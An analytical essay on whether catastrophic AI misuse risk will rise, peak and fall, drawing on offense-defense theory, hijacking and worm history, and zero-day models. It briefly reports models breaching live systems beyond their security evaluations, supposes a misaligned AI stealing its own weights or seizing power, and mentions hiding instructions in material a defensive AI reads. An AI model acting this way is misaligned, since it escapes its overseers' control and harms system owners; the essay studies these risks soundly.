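# Whether the risk of catastrophic AI misuse is temporary

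## The claim that misuse risk will rise, peak and fall

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of AI to kill thousands to millions of people or do comparable damage to society. The two most discussed cases are an amateur who produces a dangerous pathogen with an AI model's guidance and a hacker who uses AI to disable a whole region's power or water supply. Some states could do such things without AI, so the worry is mainly about individuals and small groups, who so far have mostly lacked the skill and manpower.

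Many people who take this danger seriously also expect it to pass. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, for example, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) of the AI company Anthropic forecast a "transitional period" for software before defenders gain the advantage. The window hypothesis is the general claim that the risk of catastrophic misuse will rise, peak and then fall to a much lower level. A good deal of policy depends on whether it is true. If the danger lasts five years, companies and governments can keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the public for that long and then relax, but if it never ends, no temporary measure is enough.

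### Whose intention causes the harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy and sorts AI risks into four kinds, according to who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, no one intends harm. The paper's example is an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have helped.

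Misuse, mistakes and misalignment can look identical to the victim. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If a thief had used the same models to break into the same systems, that would have been misuse. If the evaluators never meant to enter anyone's live systems, these cases count as mistakes or misalignment. The remedies differ. Better training might keep a model from going beyond its test environment, but it does little to stop a user who has a copy of the model and removes its safeguards.

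The boundary between misuse and other AI risks is blurry. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help steal its own weights (the trained parameters that make up the model). Because their definition refers to the developer's intent, it also leaves out a developer who builds a system in order to kill people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments, defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. That wider definition fits better here because the danger is the same whoever built the tool.

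### The balance that AI disturbs

Severe deliberate harm is rare, which Shah and colleagues credit to social norms, law, police, armies and intelligence services. These institutions prevent some attacks, as when police intercept a plot, and deter others through the threat of prison. AI makes both harder. It can give one person weapons expertise and a large workforce, so more people are able to do severe harm. It may help attackers avoid surveillance, but it may help those conducting the surveillance just as much, and Shah and colleagues leave open who gains more. Automation also makes an attacker less dependent on accomplices, who can refuse to help or reveal the plan, because a model without safeguards will do neither.

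Society will also need time to build the laws, norms, monitoring and controls on proliferation that the new risks require, because AI models "disturb the existing misuse equilibrium", as Shah and colleagues put it.

The window hypothesis does not follow from the idea that a disturbed equilibrium gives way to a new one, and Shah and colleagues do not claim that it does. The new equilibrium could have a much higher level of harm than the old one.

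### The shape of the curve

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if none has happened before. The window hypothesis is a claim about how this rate moves over time, and four numbers describe the movement. The start is the year in which AI lifts the rate above its earlier level. The height is the rate at its worst. The length is the number of years from the start until the rate has come back down, and the residual risk is the yearly risk that remains once defenses have matured. Anyone who holds the hypothesis is committed to a residual risk far below the height, and to its staying there. The height and the length remain open. (The same shape, applied to every threat to humanity's survival, goes by the name "time of perils".)

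The rise may already have begun. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers gave their 2025 models extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This shows when developers began to worry, but it is much less clear how far the risk had actually risen, since a novice still has to get equipment and materials and make the procedures work.

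A rough formula helps to keep the later arguments apart:

$$h(t) \approx \sum_i N_i(t)\,a_i(t)\,p_i(t)$$

Here $h(t)$ is the hazard rate in year $t$, and $i$ runs over the kinds of attack. $N_i$ is the number of people able to mount attack $i$, $a_i$ is the chance that one such person tries in a given year, and $p_i$ is the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe despite every defense. The approximation is good as long as the total is small.

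Diffusion, the spread of a capability from a few frontier developers to many users, drives $N$. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models of the day, called frontier models. Open-weight models speed up diffusion because anyone can download their parameters and run or modify them without the developer's supervision, and nobody can recall these models after release. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

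The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that helping a terrorist make a bioweapon takes a fixed level of AI capability, and that reaching a fixed level costs less every year, even if it was extremely expensive at first. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could watch only the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

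Defense mainly affects $p$. The central concept is the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must invest, compared with a defender, to reach a given level of success. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to strategic and military studies. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain which side AI helps more. They think the answer depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, what research receives funding, and what standards govern deployment. For example, defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, while attackers don't hesitate for that reason. AI has traditionally helped defenders, but *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that frontier models may help attackers more.

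Resilience is society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks without controlling who has the technology. Bengio and colleagues list measures against a biological attack, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, early detection and quarantine, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. They find little concrete evidence so far of how well such measures work against AI-related threats. Resilience matters to the window hypothesis because restrictions on access mostly buy time. Shah and colleagues rely chiefly on such restrictions, but they also want to use AI to harden society's defenses, so that people who obtain a dangerous capability still cannot cause severe harm with it. If a window closes while everyone has the capability, it will be because defenses have been hardened in this way.

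### Three ways the risk could fall

People who expect the fall have different mechanisms in mind, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The most modest version of the claim is that defenses mature against each threat separately. People find the weakness, then repair the software or develop the vaccine, and $p$ drops for that kind of attack. This version implies nothing about AI in general. It assumes only that each serious problem has a solution and that somebody puts it in place.

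A bolder version of the claim is that AI will make defense generally stronger than attack. Defenders would then be well protected even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, which fixing weaknesses one at a time cannot guarantee. However, *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) observes that the same AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another. If this is right, the claim that AI favors defense must specify a domain, and success in defending software is little evidence that AI will favor defense against pathogens.

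In the most ambitious version, aligned AI would detect and stop people who prepare an attack. Aligned AI means AI that reliably pursues the aims its developers or legitimate overseers intend. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a related idea, defensive AI as an "AI wrapper" for existential safety, which might reduce the need for hard-to-coordinate pauses in AI development. The targets could stay as fragile as ever, but this version would work only if the AI were aligned, it reached the places where attackers work, and people tolerated that much oversight of what they do.

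### Three ways it could stay high

Some attacks may stay ahead of defenses permanently. The usual argument is that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender must close them all. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* pairs this with the usual reply, that most attacks take several steps and each step is a chance for detection. These arguments alone do not settle much. The hypothesis is harder to defend in biology. Shah and colleagues judge that biological research strongly favors offense, citing contagion and a relatively low barrier to entry. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that finds offense currently ahead in biosecurity, with AI possibly tilting the balance further. One such domain is enough to defeat the hypothesis if its hazard is large and never falls, because the total hazard cannot fall below the hazard from that domain.

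Others accept that good defenses will exist but doubt that they will arrive in time. Many organizations struggle with even basic security practices, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, so a better tool may sit in a laboratory for years before it protects anyone. In a post that Martin reported on, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a reason to expect AI to widen this gap. Attackers can see immediately whether an exploit worked, and automated tools work well with such clear signals. Defenders have no equally clear sign of success, and they act on live systems, where a bad patch can itself shut a company down, so a person has to weigh each step. Chismon wrote that a botched defense and an attack may look much alike to a company's directors.

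If defenses lag behind capabilities, misuse risk peaks higher and the window lasts longer, but the risk could still fall afterward, as the window hypothesis predicts. However, frontier models keep improving, and if every new capability spreads before the defense against it is ready, the hazard rate stays high for as long as the improvement continues.

The remaining alternative is replacement, in which each threat rises, peaks and falls, but new threats keep the total risk from falling. For example, an organization that hands its cyber defense to AI closes some old vulnerabilities but creates new ones. Attackers can hide instructions in the material the AI reads, corrupt the information it relies on, or interfere with its training.

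### Defense can win and the danger still be large

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hazard rate in one world is 2% a year for ten years, then drops to 0.01% a year once defenses mature. In a second world, defenders never get the problem under control, and the rate stays at 0.1% a year forever. The window hypothesis is true only in the first world. Yet the chance of a catastrophe over a century is about 19% in that world, nearly all of it in the first decade, and about 10% in the second. The cumulative risk remains lower in the second world for roughly 220 years.

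The claim that defense eventually wins is about the risk that remains after the peak. The claim that the danger is small is mostly about how high the risk peaks and how long it stays high, at least for people who care about this century. Someone can be confident about one claim and have no idea about the other.

### What would count as evidence

Counting catastrophes is a nearly useless way to measure the risk in the short run. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 82% if the risk is 2% a year, and 99% if it is 0.1% a year. A quiet decade hardly distinguishes these two levels of risk, so observers have to look at indirect signs.

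The strongest evidence for the claim would be a dangerous capability that had spread to open-weight models, which anyone can run, without serious damage following even though people tried to cause it. While a few companies still hold the capability back, low damage may only be a result of their restrictions. Evidence that defenders were fixing software flaws faster than attackers exploited them would also support the claim. This is getting harder to do. The October 2025 update found that the time available to deal with a flaw after its disclosure had shrunk to days in some cases. Defenses that stopped kinds of attack their designers had not foreseen would be strong evidence for the claim that AI favors defense generally.

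The hypothesis that misuse risk will rise, peak and fall would be weaker if defenders in some domain spent more and more while attackers succeeded as often as before, or if the delay between a new capability and the defense against it did not shrink from one generation of models to the next. If new kinds of attack kept arriving as fast as people dealt with the old ones, that would support the view that new risks replace old ones. None of this evidence could refute a forecast that defense will win "eventually", so the forecast needs a time frame.

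Most of the evidence is about cybersecurity, and it is hard to interpret. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes live contests in which AI systems attacked and defended servers. Under strict criteria, which required defenders to keep their services running, defense showed no statistically significant disadvantage compared with attackers' success at gaining initial access. This is evidence against a large built-in advantage for offense, but the contests could have missed a modest one, and they did not reproduce how slowly real hospitals and companies patch their systems. Bengio and colleagues caution that a recorded rise in real-world attacks may reflect better detection. Martin reported in September 2026 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since a warning from Western intelligence agencies in June, and that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. Defenders may have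 used their head start well, or attackers may not yet have the strongest tools, and three months is too short to tell.

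## How earlier waves of technology misuse subsided or persisted

Some earlier waves of technology misuse did end. Hijackings of American airliners around 1970 and internet worms in the early 2000s both fell steeply once metal detectors and firewalls, respectively, became standard. Both tools already existed, but they were adopted slowly, and attackers succeeded many times in the meantime. This history is much less encouraging about a threat whose first success could kill millions than about threats that arrive as many small attacks.

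### Aircraft hijacking, 1968 to 1972

Hijackings of American airliners were rare before 1968, with eight from 1961 through 1967, counting failed attempts. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counts 124 from 1968 through 1972 and only one in 1973. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) gives slightly higher numbers for the peak years because the agency included flights that the hijacker had boarded abroad.

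| Year | Attempts | Hijacker reached destination or objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 17 | 13 |
| 1969 | 40 | 33 |
| 1970 | 25 | 17 |
| 1971 | 25 | 11 |
| 1972 | 27 | 8 |
| 1973 | 1 | 0 |
| 1974 | 3 | 0 |

By 1972 hijackers were succeeding much less often, but they tried about as often as in 1970 because people seeking ransom had largely replaced those trying to reach Cuba. The share of offenders who wanted to reach Cuba fell from 96% in 1969 to 25% by 1972, which Landes connects with news about how Cuba treated the hijackers who landed there. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted out of an airliner with $200,000, and investigators never found him. Seventeen people later tried the same thing. Three died and the authorities caught the other fourteen. Manufacturers modified the rear doors of the two aircraft types involved so that nobody could open them in flight. Landes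 thinks that by the end of 1972 the odds were bad enough to discourage further attempts.

Successful hijackings drew imitators. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) describes a 1986 study by Holden of American hijackings in the peak years. Holden found that each successful extortion hijacking led to two more attempts on average, with a median delay of 44 days, but he found no such effect from failed ones. If those averages are right, imitation could sustain extortion hijackings only while at least half of them succeeded, so a defense could end such a wave without stopping every attacker.

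The larger wave ended because airlines were ordered to search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons from January 5, 1973. Screening worked against anyone who needed to bring a weapon aboard, whatever the motive, whereas the rear-door fix worked only against hijackers who planned to parachute out. Screening could have come sooner, since airlines had used weapon detectors since 1970 on passengers who fitted a behavioral profile. According to *The securitization of air travel in the United States (1968–72)* (2024), pilots wanted extensive screening while airlines and airports preferred legal measures, probably because those cost them less. Governments did pass laws and sign treaties, but these did little at first. One of the treaties was the Hague Convention of December 1970, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes as making hijacking a criminal rather than a political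 act.

In November 1972 three armed men hijacked Southern Airways Flight 49 and threatened to crash it into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, unless they got $10 million. According to CFR Education, a teaching site of the Council on Foreign Relations, this incident made the FAA realize how many people a hijacking could kill. Universal passenger screening began within two months.

Screening probably did not cause the whole decline. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. Hijackings elsewhere in the world also fell, from 174 in the five peak years to 56 in the nearly four years after. That is a drop of more than half per year, compared with almost nine-tenths in the United States. Landes considered whether hijacking was a fad that had passed, and used foreign hijackings to measure the fad's strength. Landes estimated that halving this measure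 during the peak years would have cut American hijackings by 15 to 19%, while raising the average chance of capture from 45% to 80% would have cut them by 55 to 63%.

Landes also projected the pre-1973 pattern forward, assuming no universal screening and no further rise in the chance of capture. The projection gave between 41 and 67 additional hijackings by late 1976, compared with the 11 that took place. The exact figures are unreliable because about half of the quarters in the data had no hijackings, but the effect was probably large.

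Airport screening cost about 26 cents per passenger, or between $3 million and $9 million per hijacking prevented, not counting passengers' time. Defense cost far more than attack, since a hijacker needed only a gun and a ticket, but it still succeeded because millions of passengers shared the expense.

### Where the attackers went

Metal detectors probably stopped hijackers who just wanted a free flight to Cuba, since other crimes were of little use to them, but terrorists could switch to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler (1993) analyzed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an account of Enders's research, describes the substitution as one for one, with no change in the total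 number of terrorist incidents.

Later work suggests that displacement is less automatic. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, followed terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. They found both displacement and its opposite, diffusion, in which a security measure also reduces attacks it wasn't meant to prevent.

Dugan and colleagues collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003, with especially complete records up to 1985. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely overall. The security policies significantly reduced nonterrorist hijackings but had no significant effect on terrorist ones. This is hard to reconcile with Enders and Sandler's finding that terrorists switched away from hijacking, but on either account the policies did least to stop the people most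 willing to kill.

Displacement, in which people blocked from one method switch to another, matters less for catastrophic misuse than for ordinary crime if the substitute is less deadly. A would-be mass murderer who cannot make a pathogen and buys a rifle instead may still kill dozens, but the catastrophe is averted. Displacement is still dangerous when the substitute is equally destructive and less well guarded.

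Hijacking came back in a deadlier form on September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that airlines had trained crews to accept hijackers' demands, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the military, because for decades hijackers had wanted something. An FAA official told the commission that "suicide wasn't in the game plan" of hijackers. The government had employed about 1,200 air marshals at the peak in the early 1970s, according to Landes, but by 2001 it had 33, who did not guard domestic flights. Before the attacks, no terrorist had hijacked an American commercial aircraft since 1986, and the FAA believed that it had domestic hijacking under control.

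The four hijackings on September 11, 2001, were few compared with the 40 in 1969, but the attackers killed nearly 3,000 people. The hijackers of Southern Airways Flight 49 had threatened to use an airliner in much the same way 29 years earlier. A fall in the number of incidents is therefore weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe has fallen, especially when defenders have learned mainly from attackers with modest aims.

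### Internet worms, 2001 to 2004

A worm is a program that copies itself across a network without any user's help. On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* an estimated cost of more than $2.6 billion, including later strains. In January 2003, another worm, Slammer, reached its full scanning speed in about three minutes. Blaster followed in August 2003 and Sasser in the spring of 2004.

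Blaster, the most instructive of the four, spread through machines that nobody had updated, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw in mid-July 2003 (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*, 2003). Its size was unclear for months. *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005) gives a minimum of 100,000 infected systems, while TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs* reports a minimum of 8 million from Microsoft, which could count the machines that used its removal tool. Since these estimates differ by a factor of 80 even for a widely reported worm, early damage figures for any new wave need caution.

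Windows XP already had a firewall, and within days of the outbreak Microsoft decided to turn it on by default in new copies. Existing users had to wait about a year for Service Pack 2, a major update released in August 2004. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) explains that the update turned the firewall on in almost all configurations, which blocked the kind of incoming traffic that worms use to spread. Microsoft also pushed its customers to accept automatic updates. These changes gave users some protection even from dangers they didn't know about.

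Microsoft's figures suggest this worked. eWeek's *Sasser* quotes a company official as saying that recovery took 38 days with Blaster and five with Sasser. In Internet News' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* (2005), the company reported that Service Pack 2 users were 13 to 15 times less likely than users of earlier versions of Windows XP to be infected by some of the most common malicious programs. Microsoft had an interest in reporting improvement, and people who install updates are probably more careful in other ways. Old infections also lingered. According to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, Microsoft's tool was still removing Blaster about 500 times a day two years after the outbreak, though seldom from machines with Service Pack 2.

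eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* calls Sasser the last of the great network worms. Researchers kept finding flaws of the same general type afterward, and attackers wrote malicious software for all of them, often within days, but none of it became a significant worm. Attackers were still trying, so something must have prevented their software from spreading as Sasser had.

The article's title was premature, though. Conficker infected millions of computers from late 2008, and in May 2017 WannaCry disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations. Both spread through Windows flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Large worms had become rare, but one could still spread through unpatched machines.

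WannaCry was also ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Ransomware as a whole has not subsided. Intruders get in through stolen passwords, deceptive emails and neglected servers, so no one company can shut them out by changing a default. Many of them work from countries that will not arrest them. Each payment also gives the attackers money and a reason to continue, much as Cooper's $200,000 attracted imitators.

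Payment-card fraud moved online after chips made it harder in shops. The chip in a modern card is very hard to copy, which made counterfeit cards much less useful in shops, but it doesn't protect purchases in which the buyer only types in the card number.

Hijacking and computer worms were easier to suppress than ransomware, partly because one actor could protect many targets at once. The American government could order every airline to screen passengers, and Microsoft could change the settings on a large share of the world's computers. Defense against ransomware depends on thousands of organizations each protecting themselves, and no single actor can make a comparable change for all of them.

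### Tabarrok's argument for stability

Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that new technologies have almost never given attackers or defenders a decisive advantage, though people have often expected them to. If that is right, it counts mainly against the first part of the window hypothesis, because AI would cause no large rise in risk for defenses to reverse.

The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, so a lone criminal now carries more computing power than all of IBM had then. Yet cyberattacks, though they persist, have not overwhelmed the internet. American military spending on cybersecurity rose by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considers roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the internet's share in it. Similarly, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of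 magnitude without a noticeable change in the frequency or damage of biological attacks.

The longest data series tracks deaths in war per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate swings widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Tabarrok infers that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to be different.

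Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that real attackers are also defenders. An invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security too, so a technology that makes attacking or defending easier does not necessarily favor one side. A follow-up post, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that the more an attack threatens, the more its potential victims can afford to spend on stopping it. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, for example, the navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than its carriers were worth.

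Passenger screening fits that mechanism well. But the airlines did not pay for it until after more than 120 hijackings, whereas the navy in the example has to know about the drones before it loses the carriers.

### What the war record leaves out

In his reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe mainly objects that deaths in war do not measure the offense-defense balance. The balance describes a particular pair of opponents, usually in a fight over particular territory. Strong defenses can even raise the death toll by making a war drag on, as in World War I. Territory might be a better indicator, and it shows a large trend. Four states now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago could have held.

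Ben Stewart noted in a comment on Tabarrok's post that castles favored defenders until cannons made them obsolete, as machine guns did until tanks arrived. He suggested that the balance between offense and defense may have shifted many times without visibly changing the death rate, because governments change their plans when their prospects change.

The graph also has a logarithmic scale, so the step from 1 death per 100,000 people to 10 looks the same as the step from 10 to 100, although the second adds ten times as many deaths. O'Keefe agrees with other critics that this makes the record look calmer than it was, but grants that the lack of a trend is interesting. He also reads the graph as showing that the worst wars have become deadlier, with conflicts that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 unknown before 1600 and occurring several times a century afterward. One reader offered a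 different explanation, that wars in the 1600s could be just as terrible for the countries involved but were local, whereas the world wars drew in much of the planet at once.

An attack that killed a million people today would kill about 12 in every 100,000 people worldwide, well within the range of past wars. People could therefore use AI to cause several catastrophes while Tabarrok's graph stayed as stable as it has been for six centuries.

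The explanation for stability is also weakest for the kinds of misuse that people worry about most. Wei Dai observed in the same comment thread that a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered pathogen is not also a defender. Such a person has no territory to hold and no later retaliation to fear. David Manheim concluded that if attackers' need to defend themselves kept the past stable, people should worry more about AI and biology, where that need may be absent.

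Tabarrok's case is more persuasive as a warning against confident predictions. Many people would have expected cheap computing to ruin cybersecurity, and it did not. It is therefore fair to ask for a specific mechanism when someone forecasts that AI will empower attackers, but once they give one, this precedent does little to show that the risk from it is near zero.

### Learning from attacks that society survives

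A temporary advantage can be enough for an attacker. O'Keefe makes this argument about a misaligned AI that seizes power, and points to the many societies that a stronger neighbor destroyed before its advantage faded. The argument also applies to human attackers with access to a weapon of mass death. Another of Tabarrok's commenters, John Buridan, accepted that the two sides eventually reach an equilibrium, but asked how long that takes and "what mischief is caused in the meantime". He estimated that better logistics gave the Mongols an advantage for 60 years.

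Past data cannot rule out catastrophic misuse. The writer gwern gave the example of nuclear weapons designed to contaminate whole regions, which appear feasible but which nobody has used. This shows little, because fewer than ten governments have been able to build them, and governments normally want the planet to stay habitable. If AI gave thousands of individuals comparable power, the restraint of those few governments would be a poor guide to how the individuals would act.

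The waves that subsided did so through trial and error, which *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* describes as the usual way technologies become safer. People release an early version, see what goes wrong and improve it, but they cannot responsibly do this with a technology whose failures may be catastrophic. The harm done before a defense is in place is roughly the number of attacks it takes to provoke the defense, multiplied by the harm of each. It took more than 120 hijackings to provoke a defense, but the harm of each was usually limited to a frightening detour. A single engineered pandemic would do intolerable harm, even if society reacted perfectly afterward.

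The physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. No such recipe is known today. Nielsen expects that someone will eventually find one, but he presents this as an opinion and does not try to prove it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) concedes that people have so far dealt surprisingly well with the dangers of technology, but he doubts that this will continue if superhuman AI produces new dangers faster than before.

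The historical record is a better guide to some kinds of attack than to others. AI-assisted hacking mostly resembles the earlier waves of misuse, because attacks are frequent, most are survivable, and defenders can study each one. An attack that took down a country's power grid for weeks would be an exception. Biological attacks are rare, so defenders have few cases to learn from, and the first one that works as intended could be catastrophic.

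Defenders can also learn from natural outbreaks, failed attempts and plots that the police uncover. Flight 49 landed without hitting the reactor, yet the threat led to universal screening. But by then, five years of hijackings had made the public and the airlines willing to accept it. The 9/11 Commission found that in aviation, decisive action had historically come only after a disaster or the discovery of a specific plot, whereas protection against an engineered pandemic would have to be in place before either.

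## Why growing effort can help attackers first and defenders later

AI will probably make attackers and defenders more capable at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growth on both sides often shifts the balance between them. In their models, it helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. This pattern is the closest thing to a theory behind the window hypothesis, but it holds only if defenders can eventually run out of weaknesses to fix, which is plausible for a single computer program and much less so for many other targets.

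### Two ways to measure the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe begin with a contest success function, a formula that gives the success an attacker can expect, $E[S]$, from the attacker's effort $A$ and the defender's effort $D$:

$$E[S] = F(A, D)$$

Effort can mean money, soldiers or hours spent searching for flaws, and success can mean territory captured or systems broken into.

Older definitions expressed the offense-defense balance as a single number. If an attacker must spend 3 million dollars to overcome 1 million dollars of defense, the balance is 3:1. But the ratio often changes as spending grows, so 6 million dollars may not be just enough to overcome 2 million. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly worthless because attackers can go around it, so extending it along the whole border much more than doubles its value.

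Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore use two measures that can change as the defender's effort grows. Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker does when the two sides' efforts stand in a fixed ratio, such as one to one. Ratio-for-success is the defender's effort divided by the least effort the attacker needs to achieve a chosen result. For both measures, a higher number means attacking is easier.

### A program with 100 flaws

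Their main example from computing is the search for zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could repair them. A program has $N$ flaws, one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and $S$ is the number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not:

$$E[S] = \min(N,A) \times \frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed $N$. The fraction is the share of all flaws the defender has missed.

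Suppose the program has 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort. At an effort of 10, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender has probably found one of them, which leaves 9 that only the attacker knows about. At 50, the attacker finds 50 and the defender has missed half of them, which leaves 25. At 90, the attacker finds 90 but the defender has missed only a tenth of them, which leaves 9 again, and at 100 there are none left.

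The attacker's stock of zero-days peaks because the number of flaws is finite. Early on, an attacker and a defender searching at random rarely find the same flaw, so nearly everything the attacker finds is a zero-day. Later, the defender has found most of the flaws and already knows about most of the attacker's new discoveries. If the supply of flaws were infinite, the attacker's stock would keep growing with effort.

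By the other measure, the defender's position remains weak even after the peak. If the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker who wants one zero-day needs an effort of only 2, which is one twenty-fifth of the defender's effort. If the defender has found 90, the attacker needs 10, which is still only one-ninth.

An average is also a poor guide when a single flaw is enough for a catastrophe. If both sides have found 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker's expected stock is just under one zero-day, but there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found the one flaw the defender missed. The danger of such an attack hardly falls until the defender has found every flaw.

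Attacks that need several flaws become impossible sooner. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, for example, used four zero-days in Windows. If an attacker needs any four of the 100 flaws, the chance of having four that the defender missed is still about 85% when each side has found 96. It drops to zero when each has found 97, because the defender has then missed only three. Layers of protection that force attackers to combine flaws can therefore end the danger well before software is perfect.

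### The same curve on a battlefield

Garfinkel and Dafoe get a similar result for a ground invasion. Suppose an attacker can strike a border at ten points, with room for at most one unit of troops to fight effectively at each, and breaking through uses up twice as many troops as the defender has at that point. The defender spreads out evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come. With two units on each side, the attacker can send one unit to each of two points, where it faces only a fifth of a unit, and a total of 1.2 units get through. With five units on each side, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the attacker from getting any troops through.

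France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have been better off if both countries had spent twice as much.

### Rescorla's doubt about finding flaws

The second half of the curve requires defenders to find a large share of all flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that they were not doing so. If searching were depleting the supply of flaws, people should find fewer and fewer in a given release of a program as it ages. Rescorla looked for this decline in a public database of vulnerabilities and found only weak signs of it. On the most favorable reading, half of the flaws in a release disappeared about every 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no reduction in the supply. Serious flaws, if anything, ran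 out more slowly than others.

Rescorla went further and doubted that publishing flaws along with their fixes did any good. Every attacker learns about a published flaw, and many users take months to install the fix. If attackers would probably never have found the flaw themselves, publishing it can cause more break-ins than it prevents.

Garfinkel and Dafoe note that their model matches Rescorla's view when effort is low. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker holds 99 zero-days. If both double their effort, the attacker holds 196, so the defender's work has made almost no difference. They disagree with Rescorla about how far discovery can grow, though Rescorla explicitly allowed that research into automatic discovery might be worthwhile.

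Others questioned whether attackers and defenders find different flaws. In a June 2004 mailing-list exchange with Rescorla, Thor Lancelot Simon said that long experience had taught him the opposite, and Rescorla conceded that the question was open. A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* reported that of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004, at least 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders before the patch came out. This is probably an undercount, since Microsoft usually produced a patch in less than three months and may not have credited everyone. Ozment also found signs that flaws in the operating system OpenBSD were running out, though later work with more data showed that this started later and went more slowly than first estimated.

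Such overlap roughly shows where a program lies on the curve. If the two sides find flaws independently, the share of one side's flaws that the other side has also found equals the share of all flaws that the other side has found. When both sides put in equal effort, the peak comes when that share is 50%. Taken at face value, Ozment's 7.7% would put Microsoft's software of the time far to the left of the peak, where better tools for everyone help attackers. Modern AI tools may have moved many programs along the curve, and repeating Ozment's measurement with these tools would be a useful test of this.

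### Changing the assumptions

Garfinkel and Dafoe state three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are independent, no new flaws appear, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. A fourth, less obvious assumption is that a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as the defender finds it.

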